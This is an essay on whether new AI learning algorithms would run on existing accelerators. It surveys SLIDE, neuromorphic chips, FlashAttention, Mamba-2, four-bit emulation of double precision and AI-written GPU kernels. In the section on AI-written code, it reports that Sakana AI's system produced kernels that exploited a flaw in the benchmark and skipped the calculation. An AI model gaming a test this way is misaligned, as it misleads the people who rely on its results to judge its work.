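Fast serial chips have become more common since 2024, but for running models rather than training them. Gwern dismissed the start-up Groq's chips because they could run models but not train them. In December 2025 Nvidia took over key Groq technology and staff in a $20 billion deal, according to Fortune's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (2026), and it now sells Groq racks for generating text.

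### Sparse learning on CPUs

Gwern could imagine a return to CPUs only if networks became extremely sparse, so that each input used just a few scattered parts of the network. Researchers at Rice University and Intel had already built such a system, *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019), which trained neural networks on a CPU by skipping almost all of the usual matrix multiplication.

Their main test was product recommendation. Given one product, the network had to pick out others that the customer might want from a catalogue of 670,091. An ordinary network has one output neuron for each product and calculates a score for every one of them at every training step, although nearly all the scores are irrelevant. SLIDE finds the relevant neurons in four steps:

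1. The program gives each neuron several short codes based on its parameters and files the neuron in tables under those codes. The coding method tends to give similar lists of numbers the same code.
2. When a training example arrives, the program codes it in the same way and looks up the neurons filed under matching codes. These are likely to have high scores.
3. It calculates the scores of those neurons only and treats all the others as zero.
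4. It corrects only the parameters that it used, and from time to time it refiles the neurons whose parameters have changed.

If a neuron matches the example on a single code with probability *p*, each table combines *K* codes, and the program looks in *L* tables, then:

probability of finding the neuron = 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*K*</sup>)<sup>*L*</sup>

Chen and colleagues used 8 codes and 50 tables for this task. With those settings, the program would almost certainly find a neuron with a *p* of 0.9, would find one with a *p* of 0.5 about 18% of the time, and would almost never find one with a *p* of 0.2. In practice, it stopped searching once it had enough neurons, and used about 3,000 per example, less than half a percent of the total.

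This work suits a CPU. Each example needs a different small set of neurons scattered around memory, so a matrix unit has no large block of numbers to multiply. In SLIDE, each core handles its own example and updates the parameters without waiting for the others, since two cores rarely change the same parameter at the same time. The cores lost more time waiting for memory than to any other cause.

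With some tuning, a server with 44 CPU cores finished training in one hour. An Nvidia V100, a leading GPU at the time, took three and a half hours to reach the same accuracy with the ordinary method. Two years later, Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* that an improved version was between 2 and 15.5 times as fast as the V100, depending on the task and the CPU. They attributed most of the improvement to better use of memory, such as storing data in neighbouring locations when different cores would need it at about the same time.

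These experiments compare two algorithms as well as two chips. Daghaghi and colleagues say they did not investigate whether SLIDE could run well on a GPU. Their tasks also made little use of the GPU's strengths. Even with the ordinary method, their larger server, with 112 CPU cores, was only 1% to 18% slower than the V100.

A more serious objection is that SLIDE did not scale. The 2019 network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and more than 99% of the computation was in the final layer, where SLIDE could skip most of the hundreds of thousands of outputs. A large language model spreads its computation across dozens of layers. Critics also pointed out that recommendation is close to the worst case for a GPU because its data is extremely sparse, and that developers of much larger recommendation systems used GPUs anyway.

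The SLIDE group extended its method to clusters of simple CPUs with slow connections in *Distributed SLIDE* (2022). Anshumali Shrivastava, the project's senior researcher, started a company called ThirdAI, which trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on CPUs. Shrivastava told TechTarget's *Compare GPUs vs. CPUs for AI workloads* that algorithms like SLIDE "could be a game-changer" if they ran AI efficiently on CPUs. No leading language model is known to have been built this way. Many do skip parts of the network, but in large blocks that a GPU can process as ordinary matrices.

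### Event-driven learning on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way brain cells communicate. In a spiking neural network, each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends out a brief signal, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. When a neuron spikes, the chip sends a short message to every core that holds a neuron it connects to. That core reads the strength of the connection from its own memory and adds it to the receiving neuron's total. If few neurons spike, the chip does little work and uses little energy.

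GPUs are poorly suited to spiking neural networks, because spikes arrive unpredictably and each one causes a tiny amount of work in a different place. Neuromorphic chips therefore have many small cores with their own memory. SpiNNaker2, designed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 simple Arm processors, each with 128 kilobytes of memory. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores that run spiking neurons directly.

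Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known recent language result in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a model with 370 million parameters in which the value of every connection is either a constant, its negative or zero. This lets the chip replace matrix multiplication with additions and other simple operations. They estimated that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens a second for one user. Conventional models of similar size generated at most 15.4 on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices, and used nearly twice as much energy per token.

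Abreu and colleagues also report that Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as an Nvidia H100 running the same model, but this probably reflects poor software on the H100. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about 0.22 milliseconds. Its memory would therefore allow about 4,500 tokens a second, but the H100 generated only about 13 in the test. The H100 read long prompts up to 13 times as fast as Loihi 2.

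That experiment involved running a finished model. Results on training are more relevant to a new learning algorithm, but there are fewer of them. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report that one training step on SpiNNaker2 took 31% of the energy that a consumer GPU, the RTX 4070, needed. They also tested e-prop, a learning rule that adjusts each connection using information available while the network runs, so the chip doesn't have to store and retrace the network's history. In that test, SpiNNaker2 used an eighth of the energy of a V100 GPU but was much slower.

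*SpikON* (2026) proposes an accelerator for training spiking networks. The design was 1.4 times as fast at training as an Nvidia A40 server GPU, with 42.7 times the energy efficiency, and 26.8 times as fast as a TPU-like design with the same number of processing elements. The two comparisons are not on equal terms, since the A40 is a complete server GPU, but they fit the expectation that a programmable GPU runs unfamiliar algorithms better than a chip built around one large matrix unit.

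The main advantage in all these results is energy savings, which researchers often exaggerate. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 recent papers on large spiking models and found that none had measured a model on neuromorphic hardware. Most of the papers counted the additions a network would perform and multiplied by the energy of one addition. This leaves out the energy needed to read each connection from memory, which is about 26 times that of an addition. Oh and Lee estimated that three published models would use at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy on chips like Loihi 2. Their own tool is also uncertain, since it underestimated the energy of one real Loihi 2 program by a factor of at least 11.

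Moving data on and off the chip can also cancel the savings. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that loading a network onto a SpiNNaker2 chip and reading out the results took roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy as a CPU or GPU used.

Larger speedups exist for other kinds of work. In July 2026 a team at Peking University announced a chip up to 478 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 (Chik, 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*). The chip calculates inside its memory and is designed to model brain structures in real time rather than train AI.

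Researchers have used GPUs to build large brain-inspired language models. *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a Chinese family of models that borrow ideas from spiking networks. The larger of the two original models has 76 billion parameters. The developers trained their models on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and the biggest tests of the 2026 version also ran on data-centre GPUs.

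Very little neuromorphic hardware is installed. Sparxity, the renamed company that sells SpiNNaker2, reports that it has built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Scholze and colleagues measured up to 4.56 trillion 8-bit calculations a second on one chip, which includes small matrix units. All 70,000 chips together could therefore do about as much matrix arithmetic as 18 Rubin GPUs. This comparison understates their value for spiking networks, but the installed base would still be tiny after a large correction. If a new algorithm ran well only on neuromorphic chips, there would be no hardware overhang until factories had made many more of them.

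### Very large memories on ordinary cores

An algorithm might instead need an enormous memory but read only a small part of it at each step. It could, for example, store a detailed record of everything it had processed and search that record when it learned something new. Memory capacity would limit it. GPUs would suit it better than chips with on-chip memory, but much of the money spent on them would still be wasted. A store of 100 terabytes would fill the high-bandwidth memory of about five Vera Rubin racks, and most of the arithmetic units in those racks would be idle.

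In April 2026, Majestic Labs, a start-up founded by former Google and Meta engineers, announced a server that would suit such an algorithm better. *Majestic Labs ditches the GPU to beat Nvidia’s memory wall* (Dina, 2026) reports that the server, called Prometheus, holds up to 12 processing units and between 8 and 128 terabytes of LPDDR6, which is cheaper than the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside a GPU. With 128 terabytes, one server would have six times as much memory as a Vera Rubin rack has high-bandwidth memory.

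Everything known about the performance of Majestic's server comes from the company itself. Majestic promises 1,000 times as much memory per processor, according to TechRadar's *Startup swaps costly AI GPUs for Arm cores*, and its chief executive told Globes' *Prometheus unbound* that the server is 50 times as powerful as rival products. As of August 2026, the company had not shipped any servers and nobody outside it had tested one. Its software had produced programs for a simulation of the machine, according to Sacra's *Majestic Labs*.

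Prometheus also keeps some features of accelerators, despite headlines about "ditching the GPU". Its processing units combine general-purpose Arm cores with vector and matrix circuits. Majestic designed it to run today's models, and Sacra reports that customers might use Nvidia chips to process prompts and Prometheus to generate answers. If the server works, it will show that cheap memory can be used to run current AI models. It would be evidence about new learning algorithms only if someone found one that needed that much memory.

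### More CPU work around the same models

Demand for data-centre CPUs rose sharply in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, attributes the rise to AI agents, a new use of existing models. An agent is a language model that carries out a task with the help of other programs. It might write code, run it, read the error message, search a website and try again. The model still runs on accelerators, while the code, browser and search run on CPUs.

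CPU processing can take up a large share of an AI agent's response time, from 43.8% to 90.6% in tests cited in Huxiu's *英伟达发布独立CPU Vera，AI Agent推动服务器CPU需求与价格双升* (2026). By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast accelerators would make those agents only 1.1 to 2.3 times as fast. Many of the CPU's jobs are also serial. Ferreira's *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage* (2026) reports that Nvidia advertises its new Vera CPU for its speed on a single thread.

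Intel and AMD have raised their server CPU prices by 10% to 15% since February 2026, and Huxiu reports waits of three to four months for delivery. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a shortage that began with accelerators, spread to memory and networking equipment, and reached CPUs by July. By then, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of servers with its older Grace CPU and no GPU, according to *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* (Roach, 2026). Bank of America expects shipments of CPUs for AI to rise from 51% of accelerator shipments in 2025 to 127% in 2030.

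Agents need these CPUs in addition to accelerators. Between tool calls, the model has to read the result and decide what to do next, which takes the same matrix arithmetic as before. If the CPUs are slow, expensive accelerators sit idle, so buying more CPUs lets a company make better use of the accelerators it already has. Yu (2026), in *CPUs return to AI spotlight as agentic workloads reshape data center demand*, writes that the critical role of GPUs is "not in doubt". Even Arm, which sells its own CPU, describes the new demand as coming "alongside GPU acceleration".

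Agents could still affect a hardware overhang, because if copies of a new system worked as agents, the number that could work at once would depend on the supply of CPUs as well as accelerators. The CPUs bought for today's agents would also be available to run an algorithm like SLIDE. Chip designers don't necessarily plan for such uses. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* that Nvidia called it "absurd" to assume the company had predicted the rise of agents while designing Vera.

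### A faster way to multiply matrices

Some major discoveries about algorithms would not change the choice of hardware. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published an answer to a central question in theoretical computer science, which is how the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. The textbook method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method needing about *n*<sup>2.81</sup> operations, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true exponent to be 2, since any method must at least write down the *n*<sup>2</sup> entries of the product.

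*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2.25. OpenAI published a method with that exponent on 2 October, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the steps of an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

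For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a trillion and *n*<sup>2.25</sup> is a billion, but this does not mean chips would multiply them a thousand times faster, because an exponent describes growth at very large sizes and leaves out any fixed multiplier. If the new method takes *C* × *n*<sup>2.25</sup> operations, it needs fewer than the textbook method only when *n* is greater than *C*<sup>4/3</sup>. If *C* were a million, the grids would need more than 100 million rows and columns. Storing one in 16-bit numbers would take 20,000 terabytes, about as much as the high-bandwidth memory of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks. The million is only an example, but methods with low exponents typically have enormous multipliers. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that decades of work on alternatives to matrix multiplication that need less computation had brought minimal practical benefit.

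Memory would limit the gain even if the multiplier were small. When a Rubin GPU multiplies two 10,000-row grids, moving the data takes about a sixteenth as long as the arithmetic. If the arithmetic took no time, the whole job would be about 16 times as fast, well short of a thousand. A language model generating text for one user would gain almost nothing, because the chip spends nearly all of that time reading parameters.

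The matrix units are a further obstacle, because their circuits carry out the textbook method on small blocks. Faster methods use fewer multiplications but need extra additions before and after the blocks are multiplied, and a GPU would do most of those additions on its much slower programmable cores. Maier also concludes that the result would not change practical computing. If someone found a practical shortcut, the software would still be multiplying matrices, so its owners would have good reason to run it on the accelerators they already had.

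| Type of algorithm | Main limit | Favoured platform |
|---|---|---|
| More search and sampling | Memory bandwidth for a single branch, arithmetic speed for a large batch | GPUs, on one site or many |
| Highly serial training | Delay in each step, from memory and communication | A few very fast chips, such as Cerebras wafers |
| Sparse, hash-based learning | Scattered memory reads | CPUs with many cores |
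| Event-driven learning | Small, unpredictable messages and memory reads | Neuromorphic chips |
| Learning with a huge, rarely read memory | Memory capacity | Servers with large amounts of cheap memory |
| Current models working as agents | CPU time spent on tools | The same accelerators, with more CPUs |
| Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 | Fixed multiplier and memory traffic | No change |

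## Have new methods replaced AI hardware, or been rewritten to fit it?

Each platform in the table suits an algorithm in its natural form, but programmers often rewrite algorithms to suit the machines they have, for example by reordering the calculations or replacing one kind of calculation with another that gives the same result. AI hardware has gone out of use several times, but a new method was rarely the main reason.

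### Machines built for symbolic AI

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote facts and rules and the computer drew conclusions from them by logic. Many of them used a language called Lisp. In the late 1970s engineers at MIT's AI laboratory developed the Lisp machine, a workstation designed to run Lisp fast, as Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues recount in *Symbolics, Inc*. Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc. grew out of that laboratory, and Texas Instruments and Xerox sold rival models. Perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines existed by 1988.

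Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics declined soon afterwards. Withington (1991), writing from inside Symbolics in *The Lisp Machine*, linked the machines' decline to the market's shift towards standard equipment and to progress in RISC processors, general-purpose chips with a small set of simple, fast instructions. Neural networks can't have been the cause, because they did not overtake symbolic methods until around 2012. Lisp itself moved to the cheaper machines. Lucid sold a Lisp system for Sun's RISC workstations, and Genera, the Symbolics operating system, now runs on ordinary Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Its latest version came out in July 2026.

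The Connection Machine had a similar history. Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, designed it for AI. The largest version of the first model had 65,536 very simple custom processors, which all carried out the same instruction on different data. AI had no established market, so Thinking Machines turned to scientific computing. According to an online history, *connection machine*, the company built its next generation, the CM-5, from standard commercial microprocessors because they were gaining speed much faster than custom hardware could.

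*The Hardware Lottery* links Thinking Machines' 1994 bankruptcy to the end of funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, blames the company's own mistakes and rejects a similar explanation, standard at the time, that cuts in science funding brought it down.

In both cases, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that specialised machines could not keep their lead. That threat is much weaker today, because a single CPU core now gets only a few percent faster each year. These examples therefore provide little evidence about how a new algorithm would affect accelerators.

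### Neural networks and the GPU

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that had to wait for suitable hardware. Researchers had most of the parts decades before the method became popular. They had invented backpropagation, the usual way of working out how each parameter should change, by the 1960s, and later reinvented it twice. By 1989 they were using it to train networks that recognised images. Yet most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until the 2010s.

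Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which were too slow at moving data to and from memory to train networks with many layers. Specialised machines existed in the 1980s and 1990s, but the ones that reached users mostly favoured logic programming. Software also favoured logic, since Lisp suited rules and logic and neural network researchers had no convenient language until they could use Matlab in the early 1990s.

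Then researchers found that GPUs made for video games were good at the arithmetic of neural networks. Hooker compares a 2012 paper, in which a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, with one from a year later. By Hooker's account, the later team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. That team described three machines with four GPUs each, which is still far fewer processors than Google used. Counting processors exaggerates the gap, though, because each of those GPUs contained over a thousand simple cores.

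Much larger collections of labelled images also became available at about the same time, and researchers improved their training methods. Still, the episode resembles a small hardware overhang. The GPUs were already on sale when researchers learned how to use them, so nobody had to wait for a new kind of chip.

### Capsule networks: an idea that fitted badly

The best-documented case of a new method that ran badly on accelerators is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton developed in 2017 to recognise objects in images. An ordinary image network slides a small grid of parameters across the picture, multiplying and adding numbers at each position. A capsule network uses groups of neurons, called capsules, to represent parts of an object and their positions. It multiplies many small matrices at each position in the picture, then runs a routing step that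 strengthens the connections of capsules whose predictions about the larger object match.

*Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes an attempt to make this new operation run fast. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but had problems on GPUs and TPUs, because programs for those chips depend on kernels, small routines that each carry out one operation. Experts had hand-tuned kernels for common operations, but none matched the new one.

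One option for Barham and Isard was to generate a new kernel with an automatic tool, but the tools handled only small fragments of code, and the results were often slow. In a test on an ordinary image operation, the generated code was still eight times slower than expert code after an hour of searching. One tool beat a hand-written kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full program contains many kernels.

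The alternative was to build the capsule operation out of existing kernels. This was easier and gave the best speed, but the program had to copy and rearrange its data to fit each kernel, moving about a hundred times as much data as the calculation needed. That cuts the arithmetic intensity to a hundredth, so memory bandwidth would limit the program even if the original calculation suited the chip.

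Hooker uses the case to argue that chips too closely optimised for matrix multiplication hold back new ideas. Barham and Isard's evidence points more to software, though they say the way accelerators developed encouraged compiler writers to perfect a few large kernels and neglect everything else. But a poor first result on a GPU can come from missing software, which programmers can write, as well as from the chip's fixed circuits.

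Capsule networks might also have faded on any hardware, because it is unclear that they were better than ordinary networks. Their supporters expected them to cope better with altered images, but Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) compared the designs piece by piece and reached the conclusion in their title, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*.

### Attention with less memory traffic

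In other cases, programmers rewrote a method so that it ran much faster on the same chips. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Yazdanbakhsh's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites it as a technique shaped by how GPUs and TPUs use memory.

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the others. For every token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies each query by each key to get a score for that pair of tokens. An operation called softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

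The obvious program calculates the whole table of scores, writes it to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads them again to average the values. For 10,000 tokens the table has 100 million entries, or 200 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. Moving that much data four times takes about 42 microseconds on a Rubin GPU. If each query, key and value contains 128 numbers, the matrix arithmetic takes only 13 microseconds. The queries, keys, values and outputs together occupy 10 megabytes, so nearly all the traffic comes from the scores and weights.

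Softmax seems to need the whole table. To avoid enormous numbers, programs weight each score by *e*<sup>score − largest score</sup>, and they can't know a token's largest score until they have calculated all of them. FlashAttention works around this with running totals:

1. The GPU loads a block of queries, and one block of keys and values, into the small, fast memory on the chip.
2. It calculates the scores for those blocks and keeps them on the chip.
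3. For each query it records the largest score so far (*m*), the sum of the weights so far (*l*) and the weighted sum of the values so far (*o*).
4. It loads the next block of keys and values. If this raises the largest score from *m* to *m*′, the GPU multiplies *l* and *o* by *e*<sup>*m* − *m*′</sup>, which corrects all the earlier weights at once. Then it adds the new block's contributions.
5. After the last block, it divides *o* by *l* to get the output.

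FlashAttention gives the same answer as before, apart from rounding, but never sends the table to main memory. Training uses the weights a second time, and FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which takes more arithmetic but less time. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, up to three times as fast as existing software could.

Programmers have had to repeat some of this work for each generation of chip. The second version of FlashAttention, tuned for Nvidia's A100, reached only about 35% of the later H100's maximum arithmetic speed. The third version, released in 2024, raised this to about 75%. The fourth is for Blackwell GPUs, whose matrix units can also multiply four-bit numbers very quickly. But Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, found that four-bit units don't automatically make attention faster. Once the matrix products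 take little time, most of the remaining time goes to the softmax and to steps that must wait for one another.

### Recurrent models in parallel

Recurrent models look harder to adapt, because they update their summary of the text, *h*, one token at a time. In a state-space model, which is a recurrent model with a simple kind of update, the rule for each number in the summary is roughly:

new *h* = *a* × old *h* + *b*

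Here *b* depends on the current token, and *a* controls how quickly old information fades. Processing a text of 8,192 tokens seems to take 8,192 steps, one after another.

But two such steps combine into a single step of the same form. Suppose one token doubles *h* and adds 1, and the next triples the result and adds 4. Together they change *h* to 3(2*h* + 1) + 4, which is 6*h* + 7. The computer can work this out without the value of *h*, so it can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. After 13 rounds it has combined all 8,192 steps, and about 13 more rounds give the summary at every token. This method is called a parallel scan, and Mamba, a state-space language model from 2023, uses it in training.

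A scan keeps thousands of threads busy but doesn't use the matrix units. Dao and Albert Gu solved this in Mamba-2 in 2024. If *h* starts at zero, the first three summaries are:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>1</sub>
*h*<sub>2</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>
*h*<sub>3</sub> = *a*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>

The multipliers form a triangular grid, so Mamba-2 can calculate the summaries by matrix multiplication. A grid for the whole text would be wasteful, so Mamba-2 divides the text into chunks, uses matrix multiplication within each chunk, and passes a summary from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 128 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens needs only 64 of these passes.

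The new core was two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan, but Dao and Gu had to simplify the model to achieve this. In Mamba, different parts of the summary can fade at different rates. In Mamba-2, large groups of numbers share one rate, so building the grid takes little computation. The change barely reduced quality, and companies adopted the design. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 combine Mamba-2 layers with some attention, and Nvidia reported that they generated text up to three times as fast as similar models that use attention throughout.

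Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, apply a curved function to the summary at every step. Two curved steps don't combine into one simple step, so an ordinary scan fails. In 2025 researchers at Apple published a way round this, called ParaRNN. It starts with a guess at all the summaries and replaces each curve with a straight line that matches it near the guess. A scan can solve the resulting problem, and the solution becomes the next guess. After a few rounds the guesses settle on the right answer. The method was up to 665 times as fast as taking the steps in order, and Apple used it to train models with seven billion parameters. These models too were adapted versions of the old networks, with simpler links between the numbers in the summary.

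### Double precision from four-bit arithmetic

Simulations of molecules or materials usually need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, or about 16 significant digits. AI needs far less precision, and Nvidia has given up much of its chips' double-precision speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. The B300, a Blackwell GPU for AI, is very slow at double precision, but its matrix units are extremely fast with four-bit numbers, which can take only about 15 different values.

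In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler of ETH Zurich nevertheless used the four-bit units to multiply double-precision matrices. Their method was up to 83 times as fast on a B300 as Nvidia's native routine. It builds on the method in *Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025), which replaces one product of large numbers with many products of small remainders.

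GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision* (2026) explains the idea with the number 23. Divided by 3, 5 and 7, it leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2, and no other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same three. The remainders therefore identify the number, provided we know it is below 105 (3 × 5 × 7). We can also do arithmetic with the remainders instead of the number itself.

An entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, such as 4 × 6 + 7 × 8. The computer can find the answer without ever multiplying the original numbers:

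| Divisor | Remainders of 4, 6, 7 and 8 | Sum of products | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1×0 + 1×2 = 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4×1 + 2×3 = 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 4, 6, 0, 1 | 4×6 + 0×1 = 24 | 3 |

The only number below 105 with remainders 2, 0 and 3 is 80, which is the right answer. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is exactly one such number whenever no two divisors share a factor.

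For real matrices the procedure has five steps:

1. The program scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second so that the entries become whole numbers of up to 53 bits. It discards anything smaller.
2. It takes remainders for a set of divisors whose product is larger than the range of possible answers. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, that product must exceed 2<sup>121</sup>, a number with 37 digits.
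3. Many remainders are too large for the four-bit format, so the program splits them into digits. In base 13, for example, it can store 5 as −8 + 13 × 1, because the format includes −8 and 1 but has no 5 on the scale the program uses.
4. The matrix units multiply the resulting four-bit matrices.
5. Ordinary cores reassemble the remainders and the full answer, round it once and undo the scaling.

Most of the paper is about reducing the number of multiplications in step 4. If both numbers have two digits, the schoolbook method needs four products, one for each pair of digits. An old shortcut needs three. It multiplies the two first digits, the two last digits, and the two digit sums, then finds the middle term by subtraction. An earlier four-bit scheme needed 75 matrix products. Mazumder and colleagues reduced this to 59 by using one digit where possible, choosing the best base for each divisor,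 and applying the shortcut. They also proved that no scheme of this type can use fewer for matrices of this size and divisors within a wide range they specify.

The B300 therefore carries out 59 multiplications instead of one (60 for the largest matrices in the test), yet finishes 83 times faster than the native routine. Each four-bit multiplication must take less than 1/4,800 of the native routine's time. The chip does useful work on this task at no more than 1/59 of its rated four-bit speed, but this is still much faster than using the circuits designed for the task.

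The figure of 83 comes from a comparison with the native routine, which is exceptionally slow on a B300. Nvidia also has software that uses an earlier method to imitate double precision on low-precision units. For matrices with 16,384 rows, one setting of that software took between 108 and 134 milliseconds in different runs, and the 108-millisecond run was the fastest result of any method at that size. The new scheme therefore has a small advantage or none over the best existing software.

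The gain is also smaller on chips with better double-precision circuits. In November Nvidia (2026) added the remainder method, using eight-bit integers, to its standard library for matrix arithmetic. The method is 3.9 times as fast as native double precision on the GB200 and 5.5 times as fast on Vera Rubin. A complete quantum-chemistry calculation ran only 1.4 times as fast on the GB200 and twice as fast on Vera Rubin, because much of the program is not matrix multiplication. Scientists' programs already call the library, so they benefit from Nvidia's port without being rewritten.

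The scheme also loses accuracy because it scales each row to its largest entry, so much smaller entries in that row lose some of their digits. Guaranteeing full accuracy takes 78 products if the entries span a range of 65,536 to 1, and 134 if they span 2<sup>64</sup> to 1. The scheme fixes the number of products in advance, so it can't add more for a difficult case, whereas Nvidia's earlier software adjusts to the data. The scheme also assumes that the matrix units add whole numbers without rounding. Nvidia doesn't promise this for the B200 and B300, and an older generation of its eight-bit units would have given wrong answers.

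Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* is a project to find out when such methods are safe. It cites speedups of up to 13.2 times on Blackwell chips, but also possible hidden drawbacks in memory use and in handling awkward data.

This is an impressive port, but the task suited the chip. Scientists wanted matrix multiplication, which the chip was already built to do, though at the wrong precision. Using remainders would not help an algorithm that spends its time following scattered addresses through memory.

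### Code written by AI

Experts who can write fast kernels are scarce, which is one reason Barham and Isard's new operation lacked good code. AI systems have begun to write kernels too, but in early 2025 the best models succeeded at the first attempt on fewer than 20% of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a Stanford test. Each task required GPU code that was both correct and faster than PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks.

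Systems do better when they can try many versions of a kernel and measure each one. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important matrix kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also made one version of the FlashAttention kernel 32.5% faster. Experts had already worked a lot on both kernels.

Automatic search needs a reliable check on its results. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that made GPU code 10 to 100 times as fast. Users soon found that some of the code exploited a flaw in the test and skipped the calculation. Sakana acknowledged the problem.

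Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex helped write the code for the more recent ETH Zurich work, according to its acknowledgements. That code beat Nvidia's own emulation software in many of the tests. A researcher directed the work and checked the results, so AI was helping to carry out a port that people had designed. Inventing a new form for an algorithm, as Dao and Gu did, is a different skill.

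### Can any algorithm be recast for GPUs?

Despite these successes, programmers probably could not recast every new AI algorithm to run well on GPUs. There are many calculations that nobody knows how to split into parallel parts, and most computer scientists doubt that a general way of doing so exists. Some forms of highly serial training may be among these calculations. It is more plausible that programmers could recast any algorithm likely to matter for AI.

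Past successes are weak evidence even for this, because of a selection effect. Researchers mostly dropped ideas they could not run quickly, and few people remember those ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have 100 promising ideas and can recast 30 of them for GPUs. Ten of those 30 become well known, but only one of the other 70 does. A survey of the well-known methods would then find that 10 out of 11, or 91%, run well on GPUs, although only 30% of the original ideas could be recast for them.

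Hooker points out that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One way to reduce the problem is to look only at methods that people valued before they knew whether the methods would fit. FlashAttention doesn't qualify, since attention became popular partly because it already trained well on GPUs. Four cases do, more or less:

- **Double-precision matrix products.** Scientists needed these long before AI chips existed, and the port succeeded.
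- **LSTMs.** They were the leading method for language until about 2017, but they were slow to train. Researchers replaced them with attention. A way to train them in parallel with billions of parameters came eight years later, and only for modified versions.
- **Unstructured pruning.** Developers can delete many of a network's connections with little loss of quality, but the gaps are scattered, and matrix units multiply whole blocks whether or not they contain zeros. Hooker listed this in 2020 as a successful technique that existing chips didn't support. Nvidia's A100 added support that year for a regular pattern, with two zeros in every four numbers, so both the method and the chip had to change.
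- **Capsule networks.** They ran badly, and nobody found a version good enough to justify more work.

The results of these four cases are mixed, and four are too few to estimate a rate. They suggest that a port often changes the method and can arrive after the field has moved on to other methods.

Past failures may also lead us to overestimate how hard it would be to rewrite an important new algorithm to fit existing chips. A few researchers tried to speed up capsule networks, and they could fall back on ordinary networks. If a new method were clearly better than today's language models, companies with billions of dollars of GPUs would assign their best engineers to it and use AI systems to write and test thousands of kernels.

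Methods outside the mainstream can still suit existing AI hardware. Yazdanbakhsh worries that hardware built for transformers, the attention-based design of most language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. But a diffusion model drafts a whole passage and then refines all of it over several rounds. That process should suit a GPU well, since refining 200 tokens together is much like serving a batch of 200 users.

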